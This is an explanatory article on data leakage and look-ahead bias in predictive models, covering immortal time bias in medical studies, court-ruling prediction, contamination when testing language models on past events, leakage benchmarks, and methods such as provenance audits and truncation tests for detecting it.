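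However, patients had to live long enough to have a side effect, which first appeared after a median of 77 days. Kuwabara and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting each patient in the "no side effect" group until the day one appeared. The hazard ratio rose to 0.93, with no significant difference between the groups. The second analysis also adjusted for age, sex, general fitness and a tumour mutation, so the change is not due only to correcting for immortal time. With only 46 deaths, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

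Zheng, Otahal and colleagues (2023) used a simulation in *The influence of immortal time bias in observational studies* to show where the extra survival comes from. They generated 1,000 patients with a lung-scarring disease, 483 of whom received a drug one year after diagnosis. Those patients contributed 483 *person-years* (one person-year is one patient followed for one year) in which none of them could die. The death rates below are calculated from the study's counts of deaths and person-years.

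| How the year before treatment counts | Treated: deaths per 100 person-years | Untreated: deaths per 100 person-years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As treated time | 15.0 | 25.7 | 0.55 |
| Not at all | 20.3 | 25.7 | 0.79 |
| As untreated time | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.93 |

The patients and their deaths are the same in every row. Three-year survival in the first row is 71% with the drug and 48% without; in the last it is 56% and 53%. Zheng and colleagues set the hazard ratio to 0.55 based on a meta-analysis of published studies, so the simulation is not evidence of how well the drugs work. It shows that the accounting method alone can change the result from a large benefit to almost none. Of the 16 published studies they examined, 14 had immortal time bias, and the other two did not report enough to tell.

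A randomised trial can show which analysis is right. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe two analyses of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. The other used the same kind of data but started eligibility, treatment and follow-up together, as in a trial, and gave 1.12, which was compatible with the actual trial's result. Hansford and colleagues also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misplaced starting point.

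Correcting for immortal time does not always remove the association. *Immune-related adverse events and survival in advanced gastric and gastro-oesophageal junction adenocarcinoma* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers 327 patients with stomach cancer who took the same class of drugs as the lung patients. The uncorrected hazard ratio for having a side effect was 0.42, the same as in the lung study. Moving the waiting time to the correct group changed it only to 0.43. A *landmark analysis*, which groups the patients still alive at a fixed time by what has happened to them so far, gave 0.52.

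Although the two studies had the same uncorrected figure, bias accounted for almost all of it in one and almost none of it in the other. One reason may be that only 38 of the 327 stomach patients died in the first 12 weeks, since immortal time matters most when many patients die before the event can happen. Side effects in the skin and hormone glands were associated with longer survival, while those in the liver, gut and lungs showed no significant link. A doctor at week 12 could legitimately use a rash from week 6 to predict how the patient will do from then on.

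### Court judgments as evidence about themselves

Court judgments are convenient data for predicting rulings because courts publish many of them and each one includes its outcome. However, judges complete a judgment after they have decided the case. A researcher can delete the paragraph that announces the ruling, but the judges also knew the outcome when they completed the rest of the text.

The facts section of a judgment can be accurate and still reveal the outcome, because the choice of facts carries information about the result. If a court has concluded that a prisoner's detention was unlawful, its summary is likely to mention the fourteen months without a hearing. Had it found the detention lawful, it might have given more space to the reviews that did take place. The section on the law reveals more, since a judge may discuss a rule on compensation only because the court is awarding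 it. A model that uses these passages classifies decided cases. That may help a lawyer search an archive, but a lawyer with a pending case has only the documents that exist so far, such as the claim, the replies and any ruling by a lower court.

Medvedeva and colleagues (2023) found problems in 156 of 171 papers on court rulings. Princeton University's list, which includes their review, gives the faults as illegitimate features, temporal leakage and overlap between training and test sets. The last two are easy to introduce with court data. If cases are split at random, a model can be trained on a 2020 judgment that discusses a 2015 precedent and then tested on the 2015 case. When several people bring nearly identical claims against the same authority, the court may also reuse whole paragraphs, so the test set can contain near-copies of judgments the model was trained on.

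To predict a court's decision from information available beforehand, researchers need the documents that the parties filed before the decision, which are often much harder to obtain than the judgment. Splitting the data by date or grouping related cases would not remove the leakage from using a judgment's text, because that text would still be unavailable before the decision.

### Language models tested on past events

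Testing a language model on past events is quick because the outcomes are already known. A researcher might ask a model to estimate, as if it were March 2025, the probability that a party will win an election that June. If the model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it probably includes the result. Telling the model to ignore everything after March does not remove that text's influence. In a battery dataset, the modeller can delete the later rows and retrain, but a language model's parameters have already been shaped by the later text.

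Suppose a model can genuinely forecast a fraction $p$ of yes-or-no questions correctly and remembers the answers to a fraction $m$. Its accuracy on past questions is then

$$m+(1-m)\,p.$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $m$ is 0.5, the model gets 80% right, but it would get 60% right on new questions. Memorization also distorts comparisons between models, because a newer model with more recent training text will have memorized more of the answers, and its higher score can look like better judgement.

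Some researchers let the model search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the question. A page, like a billing code, can carry a date earlier than the information in it. A news site may publish an article in March, add the result in June and leave the original date at the top. An old article may also appear beside links to the latest headlines. Copies saved before the question date avoid both problems, but the search ranking can still leak the outcome. A present-day search engine may rank an obscure early report about a company highly because the company later collapsed, whereas a person searching in March would have had to find that report among hundreds of others.

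The choice of test questions can leak the answers even if the model has no information about later events. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions in 2024 about whether various events will happen before 2030. By the end of 2026, 100 of the events have happened and the other 900 questions are undecided. If a researcher tests a model only on the settled questions, every answer is yes, so a model that always answers yes scores 100%. A model can infer the answer from the deadline, because a question with three years left can hardly have been settled as a no. Researchers can prevent this by selecting questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the answer was.

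The simplest protection against memorized outcomes is to test the model only on events after its last training date. That date can be unclear, since developers often train a model in several stages, and a later stage may contain newer text than the main one. A stricter approach is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, which allows a fair test on everything that happened afterwards. This is expensive because each new date requires a new model, and it works only if the training documents are dated correctly. Less digital text exists from earlier years, so a model limited to it may be weaker than current models, and its score is then a poor guide to how well they would have done.

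Researchers can rule out remembered or retrieved answers by asking about future events and recording the forecasts before those events occur. This method is slow, and small question sets give imprecise results. With 100 such questions and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, too wide to separate most competing models. A question about an event two years away takes two years to score, by which time the developer may have withdrawn the model. The first results also come from the questions with the shortest lead times, so they don't show how well a model predicts more distant events.

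## How much different kinds of leakage raise scores

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by training and testing a model twice, once with the leak and once without it. *Inflation* is the leaked score minus the clean score on the same split:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{leaked}} - A_{\text{clean}}.$$

The split has to stay the same because some test sets are easier than others. When the score is AUC, one point is a difference of 0.01.

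### Five mistakes on eight datasets

Sharma made 600 such comparisons, covering five mistakes, eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits. Three of the mistakes involve the outcomes of test cases:

- *Target encoding* replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. Sharma assigned each case to a random category of about five cases, so the category itself predicted nothing. When the averages included the test cases, each test case's own outcome made up about a fifth of its feature.
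- For feature selection, Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept the 25 columns most closely related to the outcome. The leaked version chose them using all the cases, the clean version using only the training cases.
- For duplicates, Sharma copied a fifth of the test cases into the training set, outcomes included.

The other two mistakes are scaling each column by its mean and spread over all cases, and filling missing values with the column's median over all cases. Both use the test cases' inputs but not their outcomes.

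| Mistake | Average inflation, in points | Range across the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before splitting | 2.42 | 0.01 to 9.79 |
| Feature selection before splitting | 1.93 | 0.00 to 5.11 |
| Duplicates of test cases | 1.52 | −0.02 to 4.82 |
| Scaling before splitting | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Filling gaps before splitting | −0.11 | −0.65 to 0.14 |

Target encoding inflates scores more when more of the feature comes from the case's own outcome. For logistic regression, the inflation averaged 5.87 points with two cases per category and 0.61 points with fifty.

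Sharma's scaler pools all the cases, so one test case barely changes a column's mean. The scaling result does not apply to the two-slope batteries, because each was scaled with the mean and spread of its own complete record.

### Four classes of leakage on 2,047 datasets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison on 2,047 public datasets and sorted the leaks into four classes by how they work. Most of the tests used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves as the test set in turn.

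| Class | Example | Average inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaling or encoding fitted to all the data | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| Selection | Reporting the best of ten models on the test set | 4.0 |
| Memorization | Copies of test cases in the training set | 0.1 to 7.3 |
| Boundary | Random splits of data that change over time | 2.3 |

The two studies agree that reusing test outcomes matters and that scaling hardly matters in ordinary tables. Part of the 4.0-point gain from selection is a real improvement, because Roth compared the best of ten models with one picked at random, and the best of ten is often a better model. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain in datasets of typical size, around 1,900 rows, but only 8% in datasets of 100,000 rows. For this estimate, Roth assumes that models differing only in their random starting point are equally good.

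Several leaks together may raise a score by less than the sum of their separate effects. When Roth combined four leaks, the total effect was typically only 3% of that sum. The largest of four numbers is at least a quarter of their sum, so the combination must usually have inflated the score less than its largest leak did alone. Roth's explanation, that the largest leak sets a ceiling on the total, doesn't account for a total so far below that ceiling. Something else in the combined procedure probably lowered the score.

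For the boundary class, Roth compared random splits with *walk-forward* testing, which trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones. Walk-forward models start with little training data, which alone could lower their scores, so Roth matched training set sizes. In 14 datasets with verified timestamps, random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average. In 92 sets of currency prices, chosen because past prices should be of little use in predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006.

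The average of 0.023 is imprecise. The effect was positive in only eight of the 14 datasets. One of the largest effects came from credit card fraud data, where it was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full 284,000. If the average includes the 0.12, using the full dataset instead would lower the average to about 0.015.

### Why these averages do not limit target leakage

Roth's boundary test keeps the features the same and changes only which rows go into the training and test sets. It therefore measures the effect of a contaminated split, not of an illegitimate feature such as the knee point. Roth warns that 0.023 is not an upper bound, because features that use future data can inflate scores much more. Sharma likewise excludes temporal leakage and measurements made after the outcome.

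The clean scores also limit how much inflation a benchmark can show. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a leak can add at most $1-A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the AUC without the leak. Sharma's eight datasets have an average clean AUC of 0.90, with five above 0.95, so even a column containing the outcome itself would have added only about 0.10 on average.

One of Sharma's results appears to exceed this limit. Feature selection inflated AUC by 4.94 points on the Iris dataset, although the listed clean AUC of 0.991 leaves room for an increase of only 0.9 points. The added noise columns had probably lowered the clean score in that experiment before the leak raised it again.

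Another limit is the number of test cases a leak affects. Suppose a model knows the answers for a random share $q$ of the test cases and ranks those cases at the correct extreme. It can then misorder a positive and a negative case only if it knows neither answer, so

$$A_{\text{leaked}}=1-(1-q)^2(1-A_{\text{clean}}).$$

Sharma's duplicates have $q=0.2$. A model that recalled them perfectly would close 36% of the gap between the clean score and 1, a gain of about 3.6 points on average, while Sharma measured a gain of 1.52. A full-trajectory descriptor, however, exists for every battery in the test set. If it determines the outcome and the model can express the relation, $q$ is 1 and the leaked AUC is 1, whatever the clean score.

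How much such a feature inflates AUC therefore depends entirely on how well the model could forecast without it. The leak adds 0.50 to the AUC of a model that would otherwise do no better than a coin toss, but only 0.02 to that of a model that would otherwise score 0.98.

*When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) describes an accidental example of the second kind. The study predicts which of 1,343 engineering students at an Argentine university will drop out, using data from their first three semesters. The first models had an AUC of 1.00, so Paz looked for leakage and removed two administrative variables that reflected events after the outcome. AUC fell to 0.978. The inflation was only 2.2 points, less than Sharma's average for target encoding, even though the leaked variables had revealed the outcome completely.

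The study was meant to find out whether data on who takes courses together improve the forecast. The leak also hid the answer to this question, because no model can improve on an AUC of 1.00. In the corrected comparison, adding those data lowered AUC from 0.9776 to 0.9768. Paz interprets this as harm, but the difference is so small that it is safer to conclude only that the data didn't help.

Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, deliberately leaked information into a control model as a check. Their main model predicts six outcomes in intensive care, including death, sepsis and a stay of more than seven days, from a database of 200,859 admissions. It discards everything recorded after the outcome began, and its AUC averages 0.91. The control model kept those later measurements, and its AUC exceeded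 0.98.

They do not specify which outcomes the 0.98 covers. The inflation is at least 7 points compared with the clean average, at least 2 compared with the clean AUC for death in hospital (0.96), and at least 10 compared with the clean AUC for a long stay (0.88). The clean figures are a little uncertain, because the paper's discussion puts long stays and kidney injury below 0.85, while its results list 0.88 and 0.91.

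The clean model may not predict outcomes early either. Its inputs can run up to the outcome, so some predictions of death may use measurements from the final hour. Requiring a fixed lead time, such as 12 hours, would probably lower the clean model's score and widen the gap between it and the control.

### Student forecasts one week into a course

A course is harder to forecast in its first week than a patient's death in the last hour, which leaves more room for inflation. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* uses 32,593 enrolments at the Open University in Britain to predict whether a student will pass, as opposed to failing or withdrawing. About 47% passed. The study trained ten standard kinds of model at each of eight weekly cutoffs, using only records from before the cutoff. The best AUC rose as the course went on:

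| Day of the course | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 49 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean AUC | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.860 |

The study then deliberately added later records to the data used for the forecasts. At day 7, the AUC of a random forest rose from 0.715 to 0.967. This 25-point increase is about ten times Sharma's largest average inflation and closes 88% of the gap between the clean score and 1. The added descriptors in the battery study closed a similar share of the gap, raising R² from 0.81 to 0.99.

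Almost all of the increase came from assessments. When later submissions and grades were the only leak, the random forest had an AUC of 0.962. Grades help decide who passes, and students who withdraw stop submitting work, so totals for the whole course nearly reveal the result. The supposed forecast from day 7 also scored 11 points higher than one without leakage from day 56.

Inflation should shrink at later cutoffs, even if the leak is just as serious, because the clean model improves. A model that receives the whole course's records has much the same information whatever the nominal cutoff, so its AUC should stay near 0.97. The clean AUC reaches 0.86 by day 56, so the inflation would then be about 11 points.

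Two features of the study may make even the clean scores too high. The data do not include when students received their grades, so the study treats a grade as available as soon as the student submits the work, and by day 56 the average grade is the most important input. The study also does not mention removing students who had withdrawn before the cutoff. If they stayed in, some of the week-to-week improvement comes from recognising withdrawals that had already happened, as with the batteries that wore out within their 20-cycle inputs.

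### How leakage reorders methods

Leakage can change which method ranks first, because some methods gain more from a leak than others. In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates added 2.55 points to random forests, which can memorise single cases, and only 0.65 to logistic regression. Feature selection had the opposite pattern, adding 0.74 points to random forests and 2.51 to logistic regression. If logistic regression has a clean AUC of 0.800 and a random forest 0.790, average inflation from duplicates would raise the scores to 0.807 and 0.816, wrongly ranking the random forest first.

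The best model in the student data was also different with the leak. At day 7, the random forest scored 0.7151 and gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees, scored 0.7147. With the leak, gradient boosting led by 0.9704 to 0.9669. This is weak evidence that leakage changes how models rank, because the day 7 difference is much smaller than the variation between random splits.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, report a larger change for models that predict how far an item will spread, such as how many citations a paper will collect. On a citation dataset, the CasFlow method ranked first when they split the items at random, but the team's own method, CasTemp, ranked first when they split by time. They calculate that the random split inflated CasFlow's performance by 151%.

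That percentage is not strictly inflation, because the forecasting task changed along with the split. The random version uses observations of each item from a fixed period after it first appears, while the time-ordered version uses observations of all active items from the same calendar period, whatever their age. In one of the team's two synthetic tests, all eight methods had smaller squared errors under the time-ordered split, so the random split does not always make forecasting look easier.

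*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) separates the effect of leakage more cleanly. It audits a public benchmark of records of who interacted with what, and when. The task is to predict how someone's future interactions will be distributed, for example how a listener will divide their time between music genres. The score, NDCG@10, is higher when a method puts the largest shares at the top of its list, and a perfect list scores 1. The audit kept the same forecasts and correct answers, and changed only when each piece of information reached the model.

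It found three kinds of leakage:

- **Answers released early.** Three of the four datasets ask for a new forecast each day, and methods may use the correct answers to earlier forecasts. According to the documentation, each answer covers the following week. In fact it covers a single day about five days later, and the benchmark releases it before that day has arrived.
- **Records with the same date.** The fourth dataset contains yearly trade between countries. All of a year's trade carries the same date, and the benchmark passes it to the model before asking for that year's forecast. A program that simply adds up the trade, without learning anything, scores 1.000. Limited to earlier years, it scores 0.855.
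- **Records from the same batch.** The benchmark processes interactions in groups of 200, so about 100 interactions from after the cutoff reach the model before a typical daily forecast. Removing them changed the scores of two simple counting methods by at most 0.0002, because the forecasts concern a day so much later.

On the three daily datasets, removing the leaks lowered the scores of methods that use past answers by 3% to 17%. Methods that use only the interactions were unaffected. The ranking changed most on the dataset of cryptocurrency transactions:

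| Method | Uses | Original score | Score without leakage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of both kinds of statistics | Both | 0.513 | 0.454 | 1 → 1 |
| Blend of answer statistics | Past answers | 0.513 | 0.451 | 1 → 2 |
| NAVIS, answer version | Past answers | 0.513 | 0.439 | 1 → 7 |
| Moving average | Past answers | 0.508 | 0.451 | 4 → 2 |
| Longer moving average | Past answers | 0.486 | 0.440 | 5 → 6 |
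| Blend of interaction statistics | Interactions | 0.447 | 0.447 | 6 → 4 |
| NAVIS, interaction version | Interactions | 0.444 | 0.444 | 7 → 5 |
| Most recent answer | Past answers | 0.430 | 0.362 | 8 → 8 |

Once the leak was removed, NAVIS, the leading published method, fell from a tie for first place to seventh, although the top seven methods' scores then differed by only 0.015. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.46 between the original and corrected rankings. It was 0.59 for music genres, 0.69 for posts on Reddit and 0.90 for trade.

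The blends, which are Wang and colleagues' own methods, may have had an advantage because the team refitted them after removing the leaks but kept the settings that NAVIS's developers had chosen on the leaking benchmark. Even without the blends, first place among the two versions of NAVIS and the two simplest methods changed on all three daily datasets. The answer version of NAVIS beat the interaction version on all three in the published scores but lost on all three without leakage.

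## How to detect information from after the cutoff

A suspicious score is the easiest evidence of leakage to obtain, but also the weakest. Stronger checks require a record of when each value became available, the raw data and code used to compute the features, or a formal description of that code.

### Warning signs in the results

An error smaller than the uncertainty in the target is one warning sign. Suppose readings from the two-slope battery scatter by 0.005. Capacity falls by only 0.001 per cycle near the end, so noise can move the recorded end of life by a few cycles, and nobody can forecast that noise hundreds of cycles ahead. A model with an RMSE of 0.1 cycles has probably had access to the noisy readings that determined the recorded end of life. The battery study's error of 0.15 cycles was suspicious for a similar reason. A leak that the model exploits poorly won't produce such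 a small error.

Another sign of leakage is a single feature that predicts the outcome almost by itself. The modeller can look for one by fitting a separate model to each feature and comparing the scores. In the two-slope example, this test exposes the knee, but it misses features that leak only in combination, such as the curvature.

Forecasts should usually improve as the outcome gets closer, so accuracy that stays flat as the cutoff moves later is suspicious too. The clean student forecasts improved from week to week, whereas one battery model built on charging data is as accurate at cycle 1 as at cycle 150. Flat accuracy can also have a legitimate cause, such as a manufacturing defect that engineers can measure before the first cycle and that determines how long the battery lasts. Rising accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either, because a model with one leaking feature can still improve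 as its legitimate features become more informative.

A model can score highly without a leak. An exact forecast can be legitimate when the outcome is close, as with the two-slope battery 60 cycles from its end. Paz's dropout model still scored 0.978 without its leaking variables.

A modeller also cannot identify a leak by removing a feature and measuring how much accuracy falls, because the fall measures only how much that feature adds to the others. For the two-slope batteries at cutoff 500, a model that uses the current capacity and the knee from the complete curve has an R² of 1, which falls to 0.75 without the knee. A model that uses only the current capacity has an R² of 0.75, which falls to 0 without it, so the legitimate feature causes the larger fall. Removing a leak may not reduce accuracy at all if another column contains the same information. For example, a model with both the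 knee and the record length would lose no accuracy without the knee.

### What bioLeak tests

The software in *bioLeak* automates some of these checks for biomedical models. It takes a model's predictions, the true outcomes, a table of features and details such as the laboratory batch each sample came from. Its audit has four parts:

- A permutation test shuffles the outcomes among the samples many times and checks whether the real score beats the shuffled ones.
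- An association test checks whether the division into training and test sets lines up with batches or studies.
- A target scan measures how well each feature separates the outcomes alone, and a joint version tests all the features together.
- A duplicate search looks for nearly identical samples on both sides of the split.

The target scan is the part aimed at illegitimate features. It converts each feature's AUC into a score,

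$$2\,\lvert \text{AUC}-0.5\rvert,$$

and flags the feature if the score is at least 0.9, which means an AUC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. That is a high bar. In a test on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, the package's developer added a column containing the outcome plus random noise. The column scored 0.54, equivalent to an AUC of 0.77, so the scan did not flag it. The joint scan did give a significant result for the leaking data (p = 0.01) and not for the clean data (p = 0.27).

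The joint scan has the opposite weakness of giving false positives when the legitimate features are predictive. In simulations where those features were pure noise, it gave a positive result in 74% of the runs with leakage and 6% of the runs without it. When the features carried some real signal, it gave a positive result in every run, including those without leakage.

The permutation test cannot separate leakage from skill either, because a skilled model beats chance even without leakage. One simulated leak, of a kind forecasters have to worry about, copied a later biomarker reading into an earlier row. With real signal in the data and 100 samples, the permutation test was significant in 65% of runs with this leak and 57% of runs without any leak. With 1,000 samples, both figures were 100%. According to the paper, a clean audit does not prove that there is no leakage.

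### The provenance audit

A *provenance audit* checks where each feature came from, without using the scores. The auditor records the time each feature describes and its availability time. The next table lists both times for five battery features at cutoff 100. The X-ray scan is an invented example.

| Feature | Time it describes | Availability time | Usable at cycle 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at cycle 100 | Cycle 100 | Cycle 100 | Yes |
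| Centred five-cycle average at cycle 100 | Cycle 100 | Cycle 102 | No |
| Capacity at cycle 100 divided by final capacity | Cycle 100 | When testing stops | No |
| Knee at cycle 90, confirmed 17 cycles later | Cycle 90 | Cycle 107 | No |
| X-ray scan from cycle 80, analysed by cycle 130 | Cycle 80 | Cycle 130 | No |

All five features describe cycle 100 or earlier, so a check on the times they describe would pass every one. A feature becomes available only when the last of its ingredients does. If it uses raw values with availability times $a_1,\dots,a_m$, its own availability time is at least

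$$\max(a_1,\dots,a_m).$$

Software can do part of this checking. In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, the program finds the latest timestamp in the records it reads for each group of features and stops if that timestamp is after the cutoff. The study excludes fields whose timestamps do not show when someone could have seen them, unless the researchers state an assumption, as they did about when students saw their grades.

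*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a feature dictionary that marks which features are allowed at the time of prediction. It forbids later grades and totals over a student's whole enrolment, such as the number of failed courses. It also recommends comparing the model with one deliberately given later features. A model without leakage should do clearly worse than that one, so a near tie is the result to investigate, although the paper treats large differences as a possible sign of leakage.

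An audit can also go out of date. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity market data, found that the same rule for selecting data could leak in one season and not in another. Whether it leaked could change abruptly when the clocks changed or a data vendor altered its processing. The study recommends auditing old data from their timestamps, recording the arrival time of new data as they come in, and reporting both.

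The main weakness of a provenance audit is that somebody has to know the availability times and write them down correctly. The audit also checks what the code is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. If the documentation says "average of the last five readings" but the programmer wrote a centred average, which includes later readings, the feature will still pass the audit.

### Model info sheets

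In a 2022 preprint from Princeton University, Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, which cover more than timing. A researcher filling one in has to argue that the test set had no influence on any step of the modelling, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the scientific claim is about. If an argument is missing or unconvincing, there may be a leak.

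The sheet allows one justification to cover a whole group of features, as long as the justifications together cover everything in the model. This is practical for a model with hundreds of inputs, but it makes target leakage easier to miss. "Features of the capacity curve" sounds like a reasonable group, yet it could include the knee point alongside the capacity at cycle 10 without anyone noticing. A provenance table with one row per feature would be harder to get wrong.

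Kapoor and Narayanan tried the idea on research that predicts civil wars. Their systematic search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war with separate training and test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and only those four claimed that complex models were better than logistic regression. One had used stand-ins for the outcome as features and reported nearly perfect accuracy. After correction, the complex models had no meaningful advantage. The largest remaining difference in AUC was 0.01, in a paper where it had been 0.14.

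None of these four errors was visible in the text of the papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that info sheets would have revealed them all. They made this judgement after finding the errors in the code, so it does not show that the original researchers would have noticed their own mistakes while filling in a sheet. In the preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance, and that subtle leaks may still get through in fields where neither researchers nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

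### The truncation test

The *truncation test* runs the feature pipeline instead of relying on a description of it. It needs the whole pipeline, the raw records and the time each record became available.

1. Run the pipeline on the complete records and save the features for cutoff $t$.
2. Make a copy of the raw data and delete everything about the test unit that became available after $t$, including the outcome.
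3. Run the same pipeline from the beginning on the shortened copy, with the same settings and random seed.
4. Compare the two sets of features. A difference larger than rounding error signals a leak.
5. Repeat for many units and many cutoffs.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the unit's complete record, $\mathcal{R}^{(\le t)}$ the part available by the cutoff and $\phi$ the pipeline, the features pass when

$$\phi(\mathcal{R})=\phi(\mathcal{R}^{(\le t)}).$$

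The new battery's measurements from after the cutoff have to be deleted from the raw data, before any smoothing. Deleting rows from a table of smoothed capacities would not reveal the leak, because the remaining values would already include later measurements. The training batteries' records should stay complete, since an engineer would have them before the new battery starts. Cutting them too would change any scaling constant computed from those batteries and cause a false alarm.

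If a feature's calculation crashes on a record truncated at the cutoff, that can also reveal that the feature depends on later data. For example, the Kneedle method needs the end of life to find the knee, so it can't run on a record that stops at cycle 300. An engineer at cycle 300 couldn't use it to find the knee either.

A variant of the test replaces the data after the cutoff with another battery's data instead of deleting them. This helps when the pipeline rejects short records or treats the end of a record differently. The features should stay the same whichever battery supplies the later readings. Donor batteries with records of different lengths work best, because a feature based on record length won't change if the new record is as long as the old one.

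### A five-point centred average

A centred average over five readings makes a good test case:

$$\tilde{Q}(t)=\frac{Q(t-2)+Q(t-1)+Q(t)+Q(t+1)+Q(t+2)}{5}.$$

This example computes the average at the cutoff for the two-slope battery with its knee at 400. It assumes that when two readings are missing, the software averages the remaining three. The donor in the last column is the battery with its knee at 800.

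| Cutoff | Own later readings | Later readings deleted | Later readings from the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95946 | 0.96010 | 0.96000 |
| 300 | 0.97000 | 0.97010 | 0.97000 |

At cutoff 400, both deletion and replacement reveal the leak. At cutoff 300, replacement misses it because the two batteries have identical readings at cycles 301 and 302. Deletion still reveals it there, but would fail if capacity were constant around the cutoff, since the average of three equal readings is the same as the average of five. Replacing the later readings with lower ones would then reveal the leak, so it makes sense to run both versions of the test.

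Comparing a few random rows would probably miss the problem. With a cutoff of 400, only the smoothed values at cycles 399 and 400 change. The value at cycle 398 uses no readings after cycle 400, so it stays the same, as does every earlier value.

If a feature's value changes when later readings are deleted or replaced, the feature depends on later data, provided that two runs on identical data give identical results. The change does not prove that the leak raises the score. If the value stays the same, the feature may still depend on later data in ways the test did not try. For example, a feature might record whether capacity will drop by more than 0.01 in the next 20 cycles. For the battery with its knee at 400, the answer at cycles 100, 200 and 300 is no, and it stays no after the later readings are deleted, so the feature passes at all three cutoffs even though it uses later data. Deletion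 changes the answer only from cycle 389, when the drop first falls within the next 20 cycles. Replacing the later readings with zeros would have exposed the leak at all three cutoffs, so it is worth testing extreme replacements as well as realistic ones.

### What the truncation test misses

The deletion test is only as reliable as the recorded times at which data became available. If a hospital database dates a final diagnosis code to the day of admission, deleting everything after that day leaves the code in place. The test also misses leakage in a recording that was scaled over its full length before publication.

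*Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) checked for information from after the cutoff by recomputing 14 features of transaction histories on data cut at the end of the training period and again at the end of the validation period. The largest difference was 0.000000021, which is rounding error. The same procedure does flag a count of each card's transactions over the whole dataset, a feature from an earlier version of the study. But the paper notes that the test cannot exclude leakage already present in the source data.

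The truncation test also does not detect whether a feature gives the outcome away by definition, as the autism questionnaire did, or whether the way the modeller divided the cases leaks information. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tried to predict how long lines of software code survive before a programmer deletes them. Every feature used only what was known when the line was written, so all of them should pass a truncation test. But programmers often delete many lines at once. Among lines written in one half-year, 44% of the deletions within a year happened in the 100 largest events. Splitting the data by file therefore leaked information, because lines from the same event ended up in both the training and test sets. *Concordance*, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, was 0.83 with that split and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time.

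### Software that automates the check

Freqtrade, a program for testing and running cryptocurrency trading strategies, includes a command that checks whether a strategy uses future data. A *backtest* simulates a strategy on past prices. Freqtrade loads the entire price history and calculates all of the strategy's indicators at the start of a backtest, so a strategy can easily use future prices by accident. According to Freqtrade's *Lookahead analysis*, the command first runs a normal backtest, then runs further backtests for each purchase and sale separately, and reports any indicator values or trades that differ from the first run.

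Some of the command's settings are meant to prevent false alarms. It gives the simulated trader a billion units of money and a fixed stake of 10,000 per trade, presumably so that a trade can't disappear from one run because the money ran out. According to the documentation, the command can also miss bias. It doesn't check a buying rule that never triggers during the test period, so it may report a biased strategy as unbiased.

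Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built the replacement version into a system for spotting money laundering in instant payments. Software generates many random streams of payments, computes the features at a given moment, replaces every payment from that moment onwards, and checks that no earlier value changes. A companion test computes each feature with two separate implementations and compares the results. Together they found three defects that had passed human code review:

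- An account's first payment had a history of one earlier payment instead of none.
- The system confused money an account had sent with money it had received.
- A feature that should have used only earlier payments included others from the same millisecond.

Abolfadl says that all three defects would have inflated the reported performance. That seems doubtful for the first two, which put wrong values into the features but don't involve later data. The comparison of implementations probably found those. The third is a real timing leak, though a tiny one, and a person reading the code would easily overlook it. The study used simulated payments, so it does not show how common such defects are in a bank.

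A quicker alternative is to search the source code for known mistakes without running it. Flox's *lookahead detector* does this for trading strategies. For example, it flags `shift(-1)`, which moves the next row's value into the current row. This takes little effort and gives the line number of the problem. But it can find only the patterns on its list, and it can't determine what the value is for. The line in Flox's own example stores the next closing price, which would be correct if that price were the target and wrong if it were a feature.

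### Look-ahead as a formal property

A program that finds no use of later data in a pipeline has not necessarily proved that there is none. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) shows that a program cannot provide such a proof in general, but can for a restricted class of pipelines.

The definition comes from computer security, where a program is safe if its public output stays the same however its secret inputs change. Fonseca treats the future as the secret. Let $D_t(I)$ be the forecast or decision that a pipeline produces at time $t$ from input data $I$. Write $I\approx_t I'$ if two sets of data agree on everything available by time $t$, whatever they contain afterwards. The pipeline is free of look-ahead if

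$$I\approx_t I' \;\Rightarrow\; D_t(I)=D_t(I')$$

for every time $t$ and every such pair. The replacement test checks this condition for a few pairs, while the definition requires it for all of them.

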